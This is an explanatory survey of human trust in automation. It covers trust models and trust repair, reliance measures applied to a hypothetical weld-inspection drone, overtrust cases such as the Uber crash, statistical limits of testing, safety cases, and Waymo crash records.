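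The second failure lowers trust by less than the first because the record is now longer. Over many tasks, trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability and the two weights. For this engineer, trust would settle at about 0.69 if the drone was right 90% of the time, and at 0.86 if it was right 96% of the time. The engineer's caution may be reasonable, since a missed crack can do far more harm than one correct report does good.

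Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated drones. The participants steered the drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, while an imperfect detector warned of danger. For each participant, Guo and Yang estimated typical values from the other 38, then adjusted them using that person's trust ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, OPTIMo.

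The comparison was somewhat unfair to OPTIMo, which normally also uses people's behaviour, such as when they take over from the machine. Guo and Yang removed that information so that all three models would work from the same data. Their own model also needed regular ratings, and its error rose to 0.085 when it received one only every 25 trials.

Some participants did not fit the model well. Guo and Yang call those whose trust swung widely "oscillators" and those who hardly trusted the drones at any point "disbelievers". Four people gave very low ratings almost throughout. If their ratings reflected how they would act, no run of successes in the experiment would have led them to rely on the drones.

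### What the model leaves out

The formula counts every failure equally, whether the drone misses a scratch or a crack that could bring down a walkway. It also counts a failure from last year as much as one from this morning, which conflicts with Lee and See's account, in which the effect of a fault fades over time.

In *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025) use a graded measure of performance instead of counting successes and failures. Their 51 participants supervised simulated robots searching for 30 survivors, and reported when their trust rose or fell. The model compares the robots' recent rate of finding survivors with their longer-term average, so a serious lapse can have a larger effect than a slight one. It also allows for people responding differently to good and poor performance.

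About a third of participants lost trust quickly and regained it slowly. Another 8%, only about four people, did the opposite. Williams and colleagues called the remaining 59% "ambivalent", but even for this group, poor performance has nearly three times as much weight in the model as equally good performance. Failures therefore seem to affect most people's trust more than successes do.

The model also doesn't account for changes in the drone's reputation. The starting values of a and b can reflect what an engineer has heard before the first flight, but not a colleague's warning six months later. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and several robots, allows trust to pass from one person to another. In that model, one missed crack on the platform could lower the trust of engineers who had never seen the drone fail.

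Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant, but a software update can change it, which makes the old record less informative. One possible solution is to shrink a and b by the same proportion, so that trust stays the same but responds more to new evidence. If the engineer's values were 12 and 2, halving them to 6 and 1 would leave trust at 0.86, but the next failure would cut it to 0.55 instead of 0.67. The formula alone can't determine how much to shrink a and b, since a small correction to the flight software may have no bearing on crack detection.

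The model also leaves out explanations. If the drone missed a crack because salt had covered its lens, and someone has since cleaned the lens and fitted a wiper, the engineer has good reason to give that failure less weight. Experiments on trust repair could test whether people respond to explanations this way.

### Repairing trust after a failure

Designers can program a robot to apologise for a mistake, explain it, promise to do better or deny fault. Early results for apologies were inconclusive. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not.

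The same researchers later combined 22 studies with 3,763 participants, comparing robots that tried to repair trust with robots that did nothing. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful". Individual experiments can be more encouraging. In *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025), justifying a mistake, promising to improve and even denying the mistake all helped to restore trust.

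Trust is harder to repair after repeated failures. In another study by Esterwood and Robert, no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust after three failures, according to the World Economic Forum (2023). Esterwood advised against trying to repair trust before the robot has mastered the task. *Robot Broken Promise?* found that when a robot failed again, people lost more trust if it had promised to improve than if it had only apologised.

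In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. People with high dispositional trust were more receptive to apologies, so the same apology from the drone might work on one engineer but not another.

The content of an explanation also affects how far trust recovers. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), participants ran into a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. The partner then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had knowingly taken the fastest route despite the risk. The first explanation restored participants' belief in the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, but the second restored only their belief in its ability. Participants judged robots on all three qualities, and the results were the same for human partners.

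People might therefore forgive the drone more easily for missing a crack than for skipping a weld to save its battery. The skipped weld would require changing the software's priorities, since an accurate explanation would only confirm that the drone will do the same again.

Information given before a failure may work better than an apology afterwards. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, measured trust repeatedly while people rode in a simulated automated car. Trust dipped after a malfunction and then recovered, but participants given a more transparent system showed no dip. The drone's owner could likewise tell engineers before the first flight that crack detection is unreliable on wet steel. The engineers would then be less surprised by a missed crack there and would know which photographs to check themselves.

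## Measuring trust and whether it is deserved

An owner who warns engineers that the drone's crack detection is unreliable on wet steel still has to check whether they examine photographs of wet steel more closely. The owner could ask the engineers how much they trust the drone, or count how often they accept its reports. Neither measure shows whether the drone deserves that much trust, which also depends on how well it detects cracks.

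### Questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire on trust in machines began as a project for the US Air Force. Earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' own theories of trust, but Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, wanted to start from what people mean by the word. They collected 138 words from dictionaries, thesauri and older questionnaires, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which were related to trust. After dropping the unrelated words and adding new ones, they had 96. Another 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and in a third experiment participants judged how similar pairs of words were.

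The resulting clusters of words were the basis for 12 statements, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, and researchers reverse the ratings for the five negative statements before averaging all 12. The version that researchers usually cite appeared in a journal in 2000.

Words that the students linked closely to trust were almost always those they placed furthest from distrust, so Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale. But rating words is different from rating a machine. Reviewers for a scale database at George Mason University pointed out that the team never explained how it turned single words into statements, and they found no test of the scale's validity.

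*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) supplied some of the missing tests. In one study, 270 people read about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical app that had performed well or badly. Trust scores were much higher after good performance for all three. The answers also fell into two groups, roughly those to confident statements and those to suspicious ones, which doesn't fit well with the idea of a single scale. An engineer could be confident in how the drone flies but suspicious of its weld assessments, and an average score would not show either opinion.

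Twelve questions are too many to answer after every flight, so McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version. It predicted people's intentions much as the full scale did. An owner could use it often enough to see trust fall after a missed crack and later recover.

However, intentions are easier to predict than behaviour. In McGrath and colleagues' study, trust scores and a few other facts about the participants accounted for more than 70% of the variation in how willing people said they were to follow the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), where people received real advice, their self-reported reliance on the AI accounted for only 18% of the variation in how much they followed the advice. The two studies used different questions and tasks, but a gap that wide suggests an owner should not treat engineers' answers as a record of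 what they do.

A questionnaire can be misleading about who will monitor automation well. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people with a high score for "complacency", a general tendency to trust automation, detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for people with a low score. An oil company that used the scale to screen out careless inspectors might have rejected the better ones.

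It is also hard to say what score would be too high. Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Trust is Enough?*, tried to set boundaries for a nine-item scale by comparing its scores with plain descriptions such as "I trust it moderately". They surveyed 938 people who had watched videos about facial recognition and treated complete trust as a sign of possible overtrust. That is a reasonable warning, but the score contains no information about the system, and even moderate trust would be far too much for a drone that missed half the cracks.

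### Acceptance, overrides and checks

Behaviour can be recorded without relying on what people say about themselves. The drone's owner could log how often an engineer accepts or overrides the drone's verdicts, and how often the engineer opens the photographs.

These records also have gaps. An engineer who agrees with the drone is not relying on it if they had already decided that the weld was sound. Workload and company rules, as well as trust, affect the figures. The log may also look the same whether an engineer inspects a photograph or only opens it.

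Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither measure shows whether people were right to agree or to change their minds.

### Calibrated trust

Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capability, and undertrust, which they call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. They define resolution as how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the drone finds 90% of cracks on dry steel and 60% on wet steel, an engineer who would trust it almost equally on both has poor resolution.

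Specificity is the degree to which trust applies to a particular part of the machine or a particular moment. An engineer whose trust has high functional specificity may trust the drone to navigate but not to judge welds. An engineer whose trust has high temporal specificity trusts the drone less while there is salt on the lens and more once someone has cleaned it.

Trust can be well calibrated on average but have poor resolution. If half the steel is wet and cracks are equally common on wet and dry steel, the drone finds 75% of cracks overall. An engineer who always expects it to find three cracks in four is right about the average but trusts it too little on dry steel and too much on wet. The engineer then wastes time rechecking good verdicts on dry steel and skips checks on wet steel, where they are most useful.

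Measuring calibration requires expressing trust and performance in the same unit. A trust rating of 75 out of 100 does not mean that someone expects the drone to find 75% of cracks. The owner would do better to ask engineers how many cracks out of 100 they expect it to find on a given kind of steel, and compare their estimates with test results.

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called the corresponding errors of behaviour misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. Overtrust can lead to misuse and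 undertrust to disuse, but someone who accepts the drone's every verdict to clear a backlog misuses it without trusting it too much.

### Appropriate reliance on 100 weld verdicts

To find out whether people rely on a machine at the right moments, researchers need to know what each person would have decided alone. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore have people decide, see the AI's advice and then decide again. Two ratios summarise the result:

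relative AI reliance = wrong decisions that the person corrects after correct advice / all wrong decisions followed by correct advice

relative self-reliance = right decisions that the person keeps despite wrong advice / all right decisions followed by wrong advice

Suppose an inspector and the drone each judge whether 100 welds are sound or cracked. The drone is right on 85 and the inspector, working alone, on 75. The inspector then sees the drone's verdicts and may change any of their own answers.

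| Inspector alone | Drone | Welds | Right in the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 84 |

The inspector accepts 15 of the 20 useful corrections, so relative AI reliance is 0.75. On the ten welds where the inspector is right and the drone is wrong, the inspector keeps the right answer on four, so relative self-reliance is 0.40. Together they get 84 welds right, nine more than the inspector alone but one fewer than the drone alone, because the inspector corrects four of the drone's errors but rejects five of its useful corrections. With perfect reliance they would get 95 right, since both are wrong on the other five welds.

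Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI do better together than either does alone. This inspector falls slightly short of that standard. Sticking with their own judgment on two more welds would have brought the score to 86.

Simpler measures give a different impression. The inspector's final answer matches the drone's on 91 of the 100 welds, which looks like excellent teamwork. An older approach uses only the final answers, and Raees and Papangelis found it in ten of their 22 experiments. By this measure, the inspector follows 80 of the drone's 85 correct verdicts, or 94%, and rejects four of its 15 wrong ones, or 27%. The 94% includes 65 welds on which the inspector needed no help. Another ten experiments used Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, so two studies could report very different figures for the same behaviour.

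The ratios have weaknesses too. They count a false alarm and a missed crack as equally bad. If the six welds where the inspector wrongly gave in to the drone were all cracked, the crew would be in more danger than a score of 84 suggests. Using the ratios also means assuming that people have some way of spotting errors. Schemmer and colleagues point out that if an AI's mistakes follow no pattern, the best policy is to follow whichever of the two is right more often. The inspector could get close to 95 only if the drone's errors came with clues, such as spray on the lens.

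The self-reliance figure of 0.40 is also uncertain because it depends on only ten welds. A drone that made one error in a thousand would give the inspector very few wrong verdicts to catch. To test the inspector more often, the owner could mix in photographs of welds whose condition is already known and attach wrong verdicts to some of them. Someone would have to remove these photographs before the results reached the maintenance crew.

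Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Participants who also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict accepted 39% of its useful corrections, compared with 30% for those who saw only the verdict, and were about as likely to reject bad advice. The two groups' average trust ratings were almost the same, 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7, so trust ratings alone would not have revealed the improvement. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than without it.

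Explanations have been less helpful in other experiments. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were worse at resisting wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding reasons to the drone's verdicts might lead the inspector to accept more of them without helping the inspector find the wrong ones.

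### Two cases of overtrust

In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues tested whether people would follow a robot in an apparent fire. A robot first led each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it wandered into another room on the way. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing to an unfamiliar exit, though they could have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it go into the wrong room.

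In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had entered. Their reasons are less clear. They had little time, and some may have assumed that a university would not put a useless robot in a burning corridor. If so, they overtrusted the people responsible for the robot as much as the robot itself. The experiment does show that people may still rely on a robot in an emergency even after seeing it fail a few minutes earlier.

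In March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigated the crash, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact (*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). The software never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The operator had been looking down at a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit her.

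The investigators concluded that the operator's failure to watch the road was the probable cause. They also blamed Uber for poor assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its operators and a lack of measures against "automation complacency". Uber had cut the crew from two people to one. Its cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

Nobody measured the operator's trust in the car. One would expect someone who trusted the car too much to look at a phone, but a bored person who had never thought about trusting it might do the same. The evidence of misplaced reliance is stronger for the company, which designed the test so that a person would catch the software's mistakes but seldom checked whether that person was watching.

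### The work that automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why such an arrangement is fragile. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person. That often includes watching the machine for rare faults, which people are bad at. *Ironies of automation* (2020), a commentary on Bainbridge's paper of the same name, quotes the central passage, in which she cites vigilance experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

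Designers can add an alarm to detect faults, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Bainbridge thought operators were unlikely to notice after a long period without trouble.

Taking over is also difficult. People keep a skill by using it, and an operator who only watches gets little practice. Operators also need to know what has been happening. The Uber operator had about a second to find out, whereas Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it.

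A better drone could therefore make its inspector worse at spotting cracks. Someone who has looked at 400 photographs of undamaged welds is less likely to notice a crack in the next one, even if they understand the drone's limits well. Telling the inspector to trust the drone less would not restore their attention.

The owner could instead have the inspector judge a small random sample of welds before seeing the drone's verdicts. This would keep the inspector in practice and provide the independent decisions needed to calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. It would take time, and the inspector would probably be more alert than usual on the sample, so the results might make the inspector and the drone look better than they usually are.

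### How far calibration can serve as a goal

Calibrating trust is a more sensible goal than simply raising it, because higher trust would help sell drones even if they didn't work. But several papers from 2026 criticise how researchers pursue calibration. Raees and Papangelis argue that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. The behavioural evidence is also narrower than it looks, since 20 of their 22 experiments used novices and seven used a simulated AI. An experienced weld inspector may defer to an AI less readily than someone recruited online to judge hotel reviews, or may be too proud to accept good corrections.

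Some engineers want machines to detect misplaced trust during use. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRIDIT*, built a chatbot that does this for tasks in hiring, finance and law. It keeps running estimates of the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1, and subtracts the second from the first. If the gap exceeds a set threshold, the program displays a warning and sends the underlying language model a prompt meant to reduce the gap. With estimates of 0.9 and 0.6, the gap is 0.3, so a program with a threshold of 0.2 would flag the user's trust as too high.

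Ding and colleagues ran the program through 144 steps in 15 sessions and reported several faults. It based its initial estimate of trustworthiness on a general benchmark, which may not reflect performance on the specific task. They intended it to intervene sooner when the stakes were higher, but it did not. They also designed it to respond to overtrust with explanations, but correcting the answer narrowed the gap between trust and trustworthiness in all six cases they observed. A correction may narrow the gap by improving the answer, without changing the user's trust.

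A deeper problem is that about 85% of the trust estimate's weight comes from whether users accept the chatbot's answers and only 15% from their ratings. On the platform, such a program would classify an inspector who accepts every answer as highly trusting, even if the inspector is exhausted, and would offer reassurance or warnings to someone who needs a rest. Its estimate of trustworthiness depends on an observer's judgement of each event, so the gap between trust and trustworthiness is a difference between two guesses. That gap may be good enough to prompt a second look, but it would be a poor basis for deciding that none is needed.

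In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) doubt that calibration is the right goal for many decisions. They describe a hiker in fog, with a storm approaching, who asks an AI tool which of two paths to take. The tool correctly identifies the shorter path and recommends it, but that path has no shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the tool's measurements was well calibrated, but distance was only part of the problem, and the hiker might have done better to wait or turn back.

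Benk and Sokol argue that calibration needs a known right answer and a fixed question. Researchers can supply both in an experiment, but people making real decisions often have to work out what they want and what their options are. An AI may also change a user's preferences, and with them the standard by which the user judges its advice. Benk and Sokol therefore want people and AI to work out the problem together, which is roughly what they mean by alignment in both directions. Deciding whether to accept a recommendation is only one step in that process.

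One reply is that researchers could define the decision more carefully. Benk and Sokol cite a framework by Ziyang Guo and colleagues that compares people's reliance with the best possible use of the available information. They answer that the framework works only once someone has decided what counts as a good outcome. They admit that their own position also has a difficulty, since few people would call the injured hiker's decision a success, however sound the reasoning.

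Their title claims more than they show. They present no case in which measuring calibration made a decision worse, and they accept that it is useful for well-defined problems. Detecting a crack in a weld is such a problem, because engineers can check the drone's results by other means. Deciding whether the crew should return after a hurricane is a wider problem. A manager could rely on the drone's weld results exactly when they are correct and still send people back to a platform with a blocked escape route, if nobody had thought to photograph it.

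## Testing and safety arguments as grounds for trust

To judge whether the crew's trust in the drone is well placed, someone must first decide what the drone must be able to do and collect evidence that it does it. Testing provides much of that evidence, but nobody can test everything the drone might meet, so engineers combine test results with other evidence in a written argument.

### Criteria and the evidence for them

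Published lists of criteria for trustworthiness overlap but differ in emphasis. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), a literature review, identifies eight qualities: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, ethics and "regulatability". The Defense Science Board listed barriers that can undermine trust even in a competent and reliable machine. For example, the machine may not detect that it is operating outside the conditions its designers planned for. Its operators may be unable to see what it is doing, predict its next action, stop it in time or find out afterwards why it acted.

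Another barrier is that people and machines may work toward different goals. According to the Board, in many airliner accidents involving automation in the 1990s, the pilots were trying to do one thing, such as stay on the approach path, while the flight computer was doing another, such as abandoning the landing. Testing the computer alone could easily miss this problem, because the computer may be working as its designers intended.

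The table matches six common criteria to the kind of evidence that the drone's owner could collect.

| Criterion | What it means for the drone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It flies safely and finds cracks in normal conditions | Failure counts from many representative inspections |
| Robustness | It copes with salt on the lens, gusts and unfamiliar wreckage | Trials and simulations in steadily worse conditions |
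| Security | Intruders cannot take over the radio link or fool the crack detector | Attacks by specialists whom the owner hires |
| Transparency | The operator can tell what it is doing and when it is out of its depth | Trials that measure how soon operators notice a planted fault |
| Ability to be directed | The operator can stop or redirect it in time | Timed interventions, some of them over a failing radio link |
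| Accountability | Investigators can reconstruct a failure and find out who must answer for it | Tamper-proof logs, practice investigations and contracts |

Strong evidence that a system meets one criterion may reveal little about whether it meets another. A drone could complete a thousand flights without a fault and still be easy to hijack, because attackers look for weaknesses that ordinary weather rarely exposes. The criteria can also conflict, since keeping a drone on the ground prevents it from hitting anyone but also from inspecting anything.

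Some requirements are hard to test because nobody has stated them precisely. Under Britain's Highway Code, drivers who have overtaken should return to the left "as soon as you can" without cutting in. A driving examiner can judge whether someone has done that, but an automatic test needs a distance in metres, and the right distance depends on the speed, the weather and the other driver. The drone's owner would have the same difficulty with an instruction to keep a safe distance from the crew.

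### Why nobody can test every case

Suppose a simple controller has 60 yes/no inputs, such as whether a motor is running and whether the battery is more than half full. These inputs have 2^60 possible combinations, or about 1.15 × 10^18. At a million tests a second, trying each combination once would take about 36,500 years.

The drone's camera makes the problem far worse. Even an image made of an eight-by-eight grid of squares, each black or white, has 64 yes/no values. The order of events matters too, since a gust just before landing is more dangerous than the same gust a minute earlier. This is one reason the U.S. Air Force concluded in *Technology Horizons* that existing methods could certify only fairly low levels of autonomy.

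Engineers can sometimes prove that software has a property in every possible state without testing each one. For example, they might prove that the drone's flight software never selects a route across the helicopter deck. But such a proof depends on its assumptions. If it assumes that the drone knows its position to within two metres, a faulty satellite receiver could still put the drone over the deck. Proving that the software finds every crack would be much harder, because nobody can define a crack precisely in terms of pixels, so the owner has to test a sample of cases and draw conclusions about the rest.

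### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each trial has the same probability of failure, p, and one trial does not affect another. The chance of completing n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the upper limit on p at 95% confidence, one looks for the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the drone finds all 300 cracks in a test, the owner can be 95% confident that it misses no more than about one in 100. To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the drone would have to find 3,000 cracks without missing any.

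The trials must also be independent of one another and resemble the work the drone will do. Thirty photographs of each of ten cracks are not 300 independent trials, and a perfect score on dry steel is weak evidence that the drone will find cracks in wet steel.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. At the time, 1.09 people died in US traffic for every 100 million miles driven. Driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate) to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

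The distance needed depends on the human death rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At 1.4, the cars would need to drive 214 million miles without a death. A single death changes the distance much more, raising it at the original rate from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Two deaths raise it to about 578 million.

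Measuring the death rate takes even more driving than setting an upper limit on it. If the rate is similar to that of human drivers, researchers would need about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, to estimate it to within 20%. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates much sooner.

### What earlier evidence can add

The rule of three doesn't account for what engineers knew before the test began, but they can include that evidence by using Bayesian statistics. In a simple version, they treat their earlier evidence as equal to m miles without a death. After n more miles without a death, the upper limit on the death rate is 3/(m + n). If evidence from test tracks and simulations were worth 100 million miles, the cars would need 175 million miles on the road instead of 275 million.

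That credit has to be justified. Crediting the cars with 100 million miles means being 95% confident, before they have driven on a public road, that they will cause fewer than three deaths per 100 million miles. Someone already convinced the cars are safe could choose a large credit, m, and then need hardly any road testing.

Simulation can provide such evidence without hurting anyone. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that ran part of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, through about 6,000 episodes. The program crashed about four times per thousand miles, roughly 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. A low crash rate would have been less conclusive, because the simulator gave the program perfect information about traffic lights and nearby objects. The test therefore could not have revealed a fault like the one in Uber's test car, whose software never classified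 Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Another method is to replay real accidents. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the one who had to respond. These simulations test the software directly on fatal crashes, but only on ones that human drivers caused. An automated car may also make mistakes that no person would make.

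### Why a software update weakens the record

A software update weakens a test record just as it weakens the experience behind an engineer's trust. If the owner replaces the drone's crack detector after it has found 300 cracks in a row, the new detector has no record of its own, and the formula 3/n doesn't give how much of the old detector's record applies to it.

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) examines how much weight insurers should give to the earlier claims record when robotaxis start driving in new conditions.

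If a system keeps learning during use, it changes without anyone installing an update. The Defense Science Board warned that the initial verification and validation of such systems would become outdated. It suggested giving human teammates a history of the machine's training and experience, similar to a soldier's service record. The drone's history might show that it had practised on hundreds of welds in calm weather but only a dozen after storms.

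Even an update meant to fix a known fault needs its own testing. Some Waymo cars had slowed or stopped for school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms, then driven past them. Waymo changed the software under a recall in December 2025. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, began investigating whether the change had worked, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents occurred after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the affected cars.

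*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin recorded 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but its value as evidence depends on how many stopped buses the cars met, and school buses run much less often in summer. The police may also have missed some violations.

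A fault that makes self-driving cars pass stopped school buses would be hard to detect in injury statistics. The cars would usually hit nobody, so a company could have an excellent injury record while its cars repeatedly put children at risk.

### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It lets engineers combine kinds of evidence that no single statistic could capture. A much simplified case for the drone might look like this:

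| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | After a storm, the crew can safely return to a platform that the drone has inspected and passed |
| Operating conditions | Daylight, dry steel and wind below 12 metres a second |
| Argument | The drone photographs every critical weld, its software finds nearly all dangerous cracks, and an engineer examines each weld about which the software is unsure |
| Evidence | Flight logs, a test in which the software found all 300 cracks, and records of the engineer's checks |

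Setting out the argument in this way makes its weaknesses easier to find. Steel is often wet after a hurricane, so the case may not cover the flights the owner bought the drone for. The engineer checks only the welds that the software classes with low confidence, so nobody looks at the photograph of a cracked weld that it classes as sound with high confidence. The evidence also covers only the welds, although the claim is about the whole platform.

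A safety case divides its main claim into many smaller ones, each with its own argument and evidence. Waymo describes its main goal as the "absence of unreasonable risk". It breaks this goal down by type of hazard, sets criteria for each type and assesses every new software version against them before release.

AMLAS is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learned component, such as the drone's crack detector. The name stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Researchers at the University of York published it in 2021, with funding from the Lloyd's Register Foundation. It has six stages, and each produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

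1. Engineers define what the component does and which safety requirements of the whole system depend on it. The crack detector must not pass welds that could fail while the crew is on board.
2. They turn these into requirements for the model, such as finding 99% of cracks longer than two centimetres, including in photographs with glare or spray.
3. They collect data and justify their choice. If only 2% of the photographs show wet steel, they need to explain why that is enough or take more.
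4. They train the model and record why they chose its design and settings.
5. They test it on photographs that its developers have not used, and check the results against the requirements.
6. They install it in the drone and check that it still meets the requirements there. They also plan how to detect conditions that differ from those they assumed.

If the model fails at the fifth stage, the engineers may have to return to an earlier one, perhaps to collect more photographs of wet steel. The method makes it harder to present a high average score as proof of safety, because someone has to connect the score to a particular danger. It is meant mainly for models that finish learning before use, so it does not fully address the Defense Science Board's concern about systems that keep learning.

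UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation UL, covers whole autonomous products, including driverless cars. It requires a safety case but does not prescribe particular road tests or set a maximum crash rate. It contains long lists of hazards and other matters that the developer must address or give a reason for leaving out. An independent assessor reviews the case. After release, the developer must also monitor measures of whether the argument still holds, such as how often the car comes too close to a pedestrian, and revise the case if the argument no longer holds.

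This flexibility suits a new technology, since a fixed set of tests could soon be out of date, and developers could tune their cars to pass it. But it leaves a lot to the judgement of developers and assessors. A company that wants to sell its product has a reason to look for evidence for its claims and to overlook evidence against them.

A safety case for Uber's fatal test drive would have had to claim that the operator was watching the road. The safety case would have helped only if managers had checked that claim against their own recordings.

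### What robotaxi crash records show

Developers prepare a safety case before release, and crash records later provide a test of it. Waymo has published a record of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver through the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its cars with all human drivers on ordinary streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

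By Waymo's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone inside or outside the car, regardless of fault, than human drivers would have had. They had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. In that last category, Waymo's cars had about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo's count could rise, because the company leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report.

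In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, analysed an earlier period by a different method. They read the crash reports that companies must send to the regulator and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They excluded 78% of the 736 crashes in their final sample as too minor. By this standard, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%).

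| | Waymo's analysis | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | To June 2026 | 2021 to 2024 |
| Miles without a driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction | 82% | 81% |

The two reductions are almost the same, but the crash rates behind them are very different. Waymo counted minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues left out, and it raised the human rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that go unreported. Its human figures also give more weight to busy districts with more crashes. Because the two methods still reached similar results, the reduction is unlikely to come from any one of these choices. But the analyses are not fully independent, since both use Waymo's own count of its miles.

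The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined insurance claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than among human drivers overall. Waymo's cars are fairly new, and new cars have better safety equipment, so the researchers also compared them with recent models driven by people. The reductions were still 86% and 90%.

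Small samples can be misleading. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo crashed about as often as human drivers in Austin, but that result was based on two crashes in roughly 555,000 miles. After 21 million miles there, Waymo reported 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

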